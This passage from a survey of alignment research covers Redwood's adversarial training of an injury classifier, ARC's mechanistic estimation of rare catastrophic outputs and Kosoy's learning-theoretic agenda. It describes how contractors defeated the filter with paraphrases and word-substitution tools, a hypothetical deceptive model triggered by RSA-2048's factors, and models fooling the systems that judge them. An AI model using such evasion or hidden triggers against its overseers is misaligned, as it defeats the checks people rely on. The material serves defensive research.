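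One language model, trained on fan fiction, proposed sentences. A smaller classifier, with 304 million parameters, rejected any sentence it scored as too likely to contain an injury. The generator produced new sentences until one passed. Contractors labelled the data, and the team counted every "unsure" label as an injury during training.

The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 ordinary examples. The researchers then ran three rounds of attacks and retrained the classifier after each:

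1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted, which added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and people labelled the versions that still passed. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

To keep the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary example for each one it added.

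Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new failure. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time in both rows, but the tool offset most of that increase. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to defeat the trained classifier, compared with 20 minutes for an unaided contractor before training.

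More encouragingly, the final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, and the examples that fooled it also fooled earlier versions nearly as often. Training had therefore removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, with injuries implied more often than stated, but this was the judgment of one researcher who rated ten examples per classifier.

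Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The test set of 100,033 examples contained 2,447 injuries, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of them. With two misses, the true miss rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a large improvement.

The low rate came mainly from a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any text it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, which also removed roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers still preferred the filtered stories to the unfiltered ones about 49% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues warned that other tasks might not allow such a strict threshold. A story can continue in many good ways, as Ziegler said in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), but a task with few good answers leaves less to choose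 from.

He also explained in the interview that a classifier's miss rate understates the failure rate of the whole system, because the generator may need many attempts on a violent prompt, and each gives the classifier another chance to miss an injury. For example, if the classifier accepts 0.1% of injurious sentences and 75% of harmless ones, and 2.4% of the proposed sentences contain an injury, then about 0.003% of the accepted ones do. If 95% of the proposals contain an injury, the figure rises to 2.5%.

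### Whether a doubling counts as progress

Redwood had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. When it first announced its results, one reader asked whether the project had worked. The reader had expected a gain of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure. A series of doublings might eventually add up to a guarantee, but later doublings would probably take more work than the first.

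The arithmetic supports both halves of this remark. Twenty further doublings would raise the time needed to find a failure from 13 minutes to about 26 years. But in Christiano's illustration, each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, so fixing one failure gains developers one doubling. Redwood's experiment cannot show which later rounds, if any, would have matched the first three.

A member of the team replied that the classifier was quite robust by the standards of machine learning, where most models are trivial to break. The team member added that around 4,900 tool-assisted examples were few for a network of that size, and that larger models should learn more from each one. They also said that Redwood had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that good training requires good attacks. A different critic found the outcome unsurprising because hundreds of researchers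 had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers, and the best classifiers still got fewer than half the images right on a standard benchmark when an attacker could make barely visible changes.

In September 2022 Ziegler published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which he largely agreed with the sceptics. He said the first announcement had been too positive and the project had fallen well short of its target. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a character plainly dies. The final classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

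The classifier had not even learned to catch the kind of attack it trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples harmless, although about two-thirds contained injuries. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the contractors' style and flagging it more readily, which might leave it no safer elsewhere. More frequent retraining might have helped by forcing contractors to drop familiar tactics and try new ones.

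A reader, Quintin Pope, found that GPT-3 identified the injury in the 40-minute example if it first went through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model. A fair test would attack GPT-3 itself and measure how long it took to find a failure. By the same reasoning, the final classifier's success against old attacks shows only that those particular failures are gone.

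Ziegler thought the choice of task had also been a mistake. The classifier failed whenever it didn't recognize that a sentence described an injury, so most of its failures were benign in Christiano's sense. A bigger model would have made fewer of these failures, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from the improvement. He wanted tasks in which only a competent system can cause a catastrophe, since such a system should also be able to learn to avoid causing one. The disappointing result is therefore weak evidence against Christiano's plan, which he never claimed would remove benign failures, but stronger evidence against relying on a learned classifier as the judge.

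That reliance becomes riskier when another system gains from the classifier's mistakes. Redwood's generator was not trained to get past the filter. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers alignment methods in which helper models train or check a main system, and says the helpers are likely to be vulnerable. It rates the risk of exploitation as low to medium for adversarial testing and transparency tools, but high where the main system learns from a helper's rewards, because training then favours any output that fools the helper. These ratings are subjective, but they suggest that a 26-minute search by a contractor may overestimate how long a filter would hold against a system trained to maximise its approval.

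### From known failures to unseen ones

Redwood turned next to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise failures, and asked, among other things, how far training on weak attacks protects against stronger ones. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) gives evidence on the broader question of how training on known failures carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

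Less direct training generalised better. When a model learned to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The contrast fits Ziegler's suspicion that a model can learn to recognise a kind of test without becoming safer elsewhere. It also suggests that developers should keep some kinds of failure out of training and use them only to test the model.

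A score near zero is an average over only the cases included in the test. If a model passes 1,000 independent cases, its failure rate on cases of the same kind could still be as high as 0.3%, and the result puts no limit on its failure rate on other kinds of cases. Adding cases helps only slowly when there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, so the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses methods that don't depend on finding a catastrophic input.

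## 2021 to 2026: estimating the chance of a catastrophe without an example

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC kept his aim of preventing rare disasters but gave up on proving that they cannot happen. It has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Because proofs about large trained networks are hard to obtain, ARC looks instead for reasoned estimates that an algorithm could derive from a network's weights, though these can be wrong.

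### Heuristic arguments

ARC calls the reasoning behind such an estimate a heuristic argument. It starts from simple default assumptions, above all that two quantities are independent unless they have a known connection. When someone points out a connection, the estimate changes.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a small circuit with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The circuit outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both pairs contain x₂, so when the first pair is true, the second needs only x₃ to be 1, which happens half the time. The corrected estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exact. A larger circuit might have further connections like this, and nothing in the argument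 shows that all of them have been found.

Random sampling would also find the answer, but for a different reason. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, assuming the other inputs are similar. ARC's kind of estimator, which ARC now calls "mechanistic", would count only those 100 inputs as 1. It would keep its estimate for the rest at 0 until there was an explanation for the pattern, and this caution matters most for deceptive models.

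This kind of estimate can also cover events that nobody has seen. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities roughly. The estimate can be far too low if the conditions are not independent. If some trigger made all three true on one input in a billion, the real risk would be a billion times the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly miss the trigger.

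The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers that a trigger like this must leave some trace in the network's structure, and that a better argument would take that trace into account. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer calls the general idea the No-Coincidence Principle. It holds that if behaviour looks very unlikely on a simple heuristic estimate, it has a structural reason. The principle is a conjecture, and it doesn't provide a way to find the reason.

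### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on a task with known answers. The task was to estimate how often a language model, given random input, would rank a target token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely next token.

The researchers used three small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. With that many runs, random sampling has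 less than a 1% chance of producing a token whose probability is one in ten million.

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method:

- Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the target token comes up more often, then reweights the results, as Carey's second bandit post did with its guess. One version raises the probability of individual input tokens that favour the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by a technique that attackers use to get around language models' safeguards.
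- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The main version splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

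Both versions of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. The main version of activation extrapolation still beat naive sampling. A simpler version, which fitted a bell curve to the target token's margin over the other tokens, was barely better than guessing the same constant every time. The random walk did best on the larger models, where combinations of tokens mattered more.

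Rarer events are harder to estimate with both approaches. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because the two parts of the internal state can depend on each other even when they are uncorrelated.

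Wu and Hilton's setting was also far from a real catastrophe. Developers could block a dangerous token, but the behaviour that worries them would unfold over long texts or many actions.

### Training against an estimate

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation despite its poorer results because it might be useful in training. If an estimate of the chance of failure varies smoothly with a network's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which can correct only the failures it finds, whereas activation extrapolation does not require finding any.

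Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can estimate the chance that a random input would produce it at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random.

The same reasoning could apply to Hubinger's deceptive model, which behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. Suppose one part of the network checks whether two numbers in the input multiply to RSA-2048, and a match switches on the bad behaviour. An estimator that could follow this connection could calculate Hubinger's proposed penalty without knowing the factors. Gradient descent could then weaken the connection until a match was very unlikely to cause bad behaviour, even though no one had seen the model misbehave.

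For this to work, the input distribution must give the factors some weight, even though nobody can draw such an input from it. *Competing with sampling* lists this as an unsolved technical problem. To catch deceptive models in general, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be very strict, or the model might satisfy it by accident on a meaningless input.

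Training a network to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe can make the network safer, but it can equally well find weights for which the estimate is wrong. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during this training, and no one has built one for a trained language model.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

In 2025 ARC set itself a clearer standard: for any network, a mechanistic estimator should do at least as well as random sampling. It calls this conjecture the Matching Sampling Principle. In a simplified form, it states that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation of their structure, such that

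(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output),

and the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times. Sampling achieves this error on average with the same number of runs. With 10,000 runs, for example, ε is 0.01. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and it is written for the algorithm, so people need not be able to understand it.

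In this version, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, which is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must then be accurate on average over many contexts, and a short explanation cannot contain the answers for all of them.

Because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it, a second version of the principle adds an algorithm that tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in about the same time as the training takes. If it took exactly as long, it would double the total computing time, which *Competing with sampling* considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

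The principle is weaker than the worst-case guarantees that Christiano had earlier tried to get from regret bounds, because it requires accuracy only on average over contexts or over the random choices made in training. Matching sampling is also of little use for very rare events. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹² and the budget is a million runs, the formula allows an error of about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the true risk, so an estimator that answered "zero" would meet the standard. ARC expects that in practice an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. The safety case depends mostly on this expectation, which is not part of the principle.

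No one can yet prove or refute the principle as a whole, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC instead works on particular kinds of networks and problems, where it can compare an estimator directly with sampling.

### Results for random networks

The most developed case is the multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied such networks before training, when their weights are still random. They estimated a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

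The algorithm starts with a statistical summary of all the inputs and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. In a wide random network these departures are small, so the algorithm can leave out the highest orders. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

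Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the algorithm takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. Ignoring constants, it would therefore be 1,000 times faster than sampling on a network 1,000 neurons wide. The proof averages over random weights and covers only neurons whose response is a polynomial.

The experiments used the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative values, in networks up to 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With four, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code.

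The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have given an estimate of zero. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network eight neurons wide to imitate one sixteen neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

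ARC has similar algorithms for several mathematical problems that involve no training. For example, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers random logic formulas, where the task is to estimate the fraction of possible assignments that make a formula true.

The algorithm is still weak on deep networks, even random ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the company AIcrowd ran a public contest in 2026 to improve on it, and ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best possible methods would avoid sampling entirely. In the first scored phase, which used networks 32 layers deep, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then made the networks four times as wide and half as deep,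 partly to give ARC's kind of method a better chance. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, reports that the advantage of one of ARC's algorithms fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32.

### From random to trained networks

A random network has no goals and cannot deceive anyone, so the agenda depends on extending these results to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each training step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm would leave them out. In late 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for a network with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained.

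Finding explanations has long been the weak point. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying and using structure. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compressed description. For example, the weights of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, follow from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That description is very short, but recovering the weights from it requires repeating the whole training, so an estimator would also need longer descriptions that take less time to run.

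ARC also doubts that anyone could extract the explanation from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no one can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm equally well, inspecting them would not recover the algorithm in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training creates it.

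Winer lists further gaps:

- The theory assumes a precisely defined distribution of inputs, while developers know the questions people ask a chatbot only through examples.
- Someone must define which outcomes count as good or catastrophic, and ARC has spent little time on this recently.
- A capable model might fool whatever system judges its outputs. ARC hopes to detect outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as a hacked camera, but nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

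David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of it. An explanation is limited in size and computation, so the algorithm that builds it must select which of a network's many behaviours to cover. Matolcsi considers this problem crucial to explaining anything interesting and knows of no way to solve it. This is a particular problem for rare catastrophes, because an explanation that accounts well for average performance could easily omit them. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans.

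Christiano doesn't present the agenda as a likely solution. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and his hope that AI systems will help find the answer. AI systems already contribute to ARC's mathematics. ARC had conjectured that mechanistic estimators could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that this holds for several problems but is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which leaves open the original principle that mechanistic estimators can always match sampling.

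## 2018 to 2026: Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

ARC settled for estimates that can be wrong, but Vanessa Kosoy still wants theorems, so she studies abstract models of agents instead of trained networks. Kosoy, an independent researcher supported by MIRI, set out her programme in 2018 and revised it in a 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least to support the claim with strong conjectures, as cryptographers do.

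### Intelligence and alignment as regret bounds

Kosoy begins with a precise criterion and then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. Most alignment researchers instead begin with an algorithm that might lead to AGI and look for ways to make it safe. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first" and the more common one "algorithms-first".

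Kosoy's criterion for intelligence is a regret bound. She defines intelligence as the ability to pursue goals effectively in an environment that the agent does not fully know. She considers an agent to have learned which hypothesis is true once it acts as well as if it had known the truth. AIXI is optimal on average over all computable worlds, but this does not guarantee that it performs well in ours. Kosoy thinks human history hints that a stronger guarantee is possible, because evolution selected people for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, and they can also design rockets.

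To turn this into a criterion for alignment, Kosoy measures performance by the user's values. An AI system is aligned if it comes close to maximising the expected value of the user's utility function, given the user's own beliefs. The quantity to bound is then

Loss = (highest expected value of any policy) − (expected value of the AI's policy),

with the user's utility function and beliefs in both terms. It may seem odd to use the user's beliefs when the AI could have better ones. But a user who is deciding whether to run the system can judge it only by her own beliefs, and an AI that starts from them and sees more evidence will still make better decisions than she would. The hard part is that the AI does not observe the utility function, so a proof has to show that it can learn enough about it.

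Even without traps, it is unclear what form a regret bound should take. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after typing a 40-bit password, and every wrong attempt sends it back to the start. The environment takes about 40 bits to describe, and the agent can get from any state to any other in about 40 steps. Yet it will need about 550 billion attempts on average to find the password. So no algorithm can have regret that grows only modestly with the complexity of its environment. Kosoy suggests treating the password as random noise, which nobody expects an agent to predict, but she has not yet proved a bound of this kind.

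### Why experiments are not enough for Kosoy

Kosoy thinks people may get only one chance to align a very capable system, so they could not learn from a failure. Evidence from weaker systems helps only if it carries over to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms, and without an underlying theory it is hard to know when it does. Anthropic found that training on fictional dilemmas improved results on one test but not on separate audits, which is a small example of the problem, though nobody could have predicted it from Kosoy's theorems.

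A proof would reduce the question to whether the stated assumptions hold, whereas a chain of heuristic arguments may depend on assumptions that nobody has noticed. The stated assumptions could still fail, and Kosoy compares such a proof to a provably secure protocol, which does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. She also expects theory to help even if nobody calculates with it, just as engineers reason better about engines if they have the concepts of heat, work and temperature. Will Petillo, introducing the 2023 *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, makes the related point that disagreements become a clash of intuitions if nobody defines what it means for an AI to have goals.

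Kosoy's most ambitious argument concerns aspects of intelligent agency that nobody understands. If an AI lacks such an aspect, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems. If it has the aspect, it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it when the AI has an aspect they don't understand. The argument is weaker if designers can aim for something broader, such as corrigibility. Kosoy is pessimistic about this because she doesn't consider corrigibility a natural concept, so she expects it to be hard to formalise.

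Kosoy expects researchers to estimate some quantities from experiments with weak AI, and she would accept heuristics that make a system more capable without breaking the assumptions of the safety proof. If such a heuristic failed, the system would be less useful but still aligned.

### Handing control to a mentor

No agent can have low regret in every environment with traps, so Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lets the agent hand control to a mentor, whom she calls the advisor. She had in mind tasks such as surgery or operating a spacecraft, where fatal mistakes are unacceptable even in training and no simulation is accurate enough. As far as she knew, nobody had previously proved a regret bound for an agent that asks for help.

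The mentor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so it never enters a trap.
- The mentor takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than some fixed ε.

The second condition is mild. If ε is 1%, almost 99% of the mentor's actions can be useless, as long as they are harmless. An agent that always delegated could then do very badly, so a good learner has to outperform its mentor.

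The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It gives them equal probability and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws a hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling, and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent acts. If not, it delegates, and observes what the mentor does and what happens next.
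3. It updates its beliefs after every round and deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, an action that passes the check is one the real mentor might take, so it cannot lead into a trap. The agent is in danger only if it deletes the true hypothesis by mistake. The chance of this is at most about ηN, which is 1% for N = 10 hypotheses and a threshold of η = 0.001.

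Suppose a machine has three buttons. One gives 1 point, one does nothing, and one destroys the machine. There are six ways to assign these effects to the buttons, so the agent has six hypotheses. In all of them, the mentor presses the rewarding button 10% of the time and the useless one 90% of the time. At first, every button is destructive under some hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the mentor. If the mentor presses the useless button, two hypotheses remain, and they differ in which of the other buttons is destructive. The agent keeps delegating until the mentor presses the rewarding button, and from then on it presses that button itself.

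On average this takes ten delegations, nine of which earn no points. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent averages a total of 9,991 points, compared with 1,000 for the mentor. Without a mentor, the agent would have had to guess.

Kosoy's theorem covers any finite list of environments with finitely many states and actions. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so it effectively plans over a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Its total regret is of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of a trillion rounds would have a total regret of about a billion and delegate about 1,000 times.

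The constants are large, however, because the worst-case bound also grows faster than N^(3/2). For the three-button machine, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds a million rounds, although the actual expected loss is nine points. With 1,000 hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the horizon must exceed 10²⁰ rounds. The theorem also limits only expected regret, so an agent guaranteed to lose at most 0.1% of the possible value on average could still have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing everything.

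In 2018 Kosoy had argued that delegation could also protect against a version of Christiano's simulation hypothesis in which a distant superintelligence runs the simulation to make the AI misbehave at a critical moment. When the difference between the simulation and Earth starts to affect which action is safe, the AI delegates to the mentor. The mentor acts as someone on Earth would, so the AI discards the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy acknowledged that the attack might still work if the AI considered the simulation overwhelmingly more likely than Earth. In that case, the 2019 algorithm might already have deleted the true hypothesis.

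### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Delegation does not help an agent if the true hypothesis is missing from its list. From 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this failure of realizability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. In the basic version, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. It does not assign probabilities to the distributions themselves. Kosoy describes this as a game against an adversary called Murphy.

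Suppose an agent decides every morning whether to carry an umbrella. With an umbrella, its day is worth 0.5 in any weather. Without one, the day is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The agent's hypothesis is that the chance of rain is always between 20% and 60%, but it doesn't know where in that range the chance will be on any given day.

| | 20% chance of rain | 60% chance of rain | Worst case |
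|---|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Umbrella | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent carries the umbrella. A Bayesian who considered every value in the range equally likely would expect 0.6 without the umbrella and leave it at home. If the chance of rain were constant, the Bayesian would eventually learn it. But if the weather follows a pattern that matches none of the Bayesian's hypotheses, the Bayesian may never learn to do well, while the infra-Bayesian agent is still guaranteed 0.5 a day.

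An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn. Suppose it considers a second hypothesis, that the chance of rain is always between 20% and 30%. If this is true, going without an umbrella is worth at least 0.7 a day. The agent's regret over T rounds compares it with someone who knows which hypothesis is true but not what the adversary will do:

Regret = T · V* − (learner's expected total reward)

Here V* is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, 0.5 for the wide range and 0.7 for the narrow one.

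This benchmark is weaker than the usual one. If the wide hypothesis is true but the chance of rain happens to stay at 20%, an agent that always carries an umbrella earns 0.5 a day when it could have earned 0.8, yet it still has no regret by this benchmark. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees a lower reward. The theory still needs one hypothesis on the list to be correct, though that hypothesis need not be complete. A small agent can satisfy this assumption in a world too complex for it to model, because the hypothesis only has to describe a few reliable regularities.

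The agent must also update its beliefs without abandoning a good plan halfway, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how. After an observation, a Bayesian agent can forget what would have happened otherwise, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what that was worth. It needs the record because the distribution that is worst overall may not be the worst on the branch the agent has reached. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 40%, and the agent's plan was worth 0.5 on the other branch. The agent then adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to 40% of its future value. It does this for every distribution in the set and rescales the results, so the plan that looked best at the start still looks best.

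Aryal and colleagues built the first working version, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learners in an uncertain environment. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Environments like this one, which react to an agent's policy and not only to its actions, are difficult for ordinary reinforcement learning. Kosoy counts the ability to represent them among the theory's main advantages.

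### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

The usual response to unrealizability is agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in a class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that this generally takes far too much data in reinforcement learning and is hopeless for bandits with many policies. Infra-Bayesian regret is an alternative, and three papers have shown how small it can be.

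In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), her master's thesis, Kosoy studied bandits whose hypotheses are sets of distributions. For a large class of these bandits, she proved regret of order √T over T rounds, the same dependence on T as for ordinary linear bandits. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extended the theory to problems with richer observations, including reinforcement learning with a modest number of states. Neither paper showed that its learner could run in a reasonable time.

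Kosoy and Pathak found a case where one can. Arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another. Both balls may have many dimensions, and the reward is a known linear function of both the arm and the outcome. The true hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of each arm must satisfy. In every round the adversary may pick any distribution whose average satisfies them. The learner isn't given the equations, so it records the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen and plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward according to this record.

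This estimate is optimistic because the record leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary has not yet used. If the outcomes match the record, the learner earns nearly V* or more. If they don't, the learner loses some reward but expands its record, which can happen only about log T times because of the geometry.

In the simpler version of the algorithm, the learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds. It may lose about n points in a block with surprising outcomes and about √n in any other. With T/n blocks, the total loss, or regret, is of order n + T/√n, which is T^(2/3) for the best choice of n, ignoring logarithms. A better version ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the regret to order √T. Over a million rounds, it falls from about 10,000 points to 1,000, ignoring constants. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the researchers' notes.

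No learner can do better than order √T here. Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to let the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, which is a natural case because the possible probabilities of several outcomes form a simplex. Finding the best arm is then hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy for someone who knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

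### A proposal for learning the user's values

None of these theorems shows how an AI would find out what its user wants. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines a proposal called Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI pursues the same goals as its user, but more effectively. For every hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. find all the agents among the computations that the universe runs;
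2. identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one;
3. infer the user's utility function.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the hypotheses, judging the policy under each hypothesis by the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

In the second step, the AI would use cause and effect to identify the user. If it starts up in a room where it watches the user and she reads its output, the two affect each other more quickly and directly than either affects anyone else. The AI would consider the user only as she was before it began to influence her, so it would gain nothing by changing her values.

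For the other two steps, Kosoy has proposed a measure of agency. One can explain any behaviour by a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, but describing this function takes as many bits as describing the behaviour. Under this measure, a program is therefore an agent only if a simpler combination of goals and beliefs explains what it does.

Watching what people do is not enough to learn what they want. Kosoy gives the example of someone who turns down a $100 bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov. An AI that could beat Kasparov cannot tell from this whether she expects to lose, dislikes chess or doesn't want the money. Superimitation would treat her as a program and consider what she would do in other situations, such as a game against a beginner. How to get this information about a real human brain is an open question.

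The proposal is called "physicalist" because the AI's hypotheses describe the universe from no particular point of view, whereas AIXI's describe only its own actions and observations. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe with similar priors and mostly the same evidence will reach similar beliefs. If so, a simulator could not easily mislead the AI without also misleading the user. The conjecture is informal, and it applies to the user only if people reason like physicalist agents. The framework also could not represent a wish that some computation not happen. Kosoy later called this by far the framework's biggest problem and proposed a solution.

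No theorem covers the whole proposal, and Kosoy's argument for the agenda does not depend on the proposal. She wants to develop the general theory first, then analyse a toy version and gradually make its assumptions more realistic.

### Objections and replies

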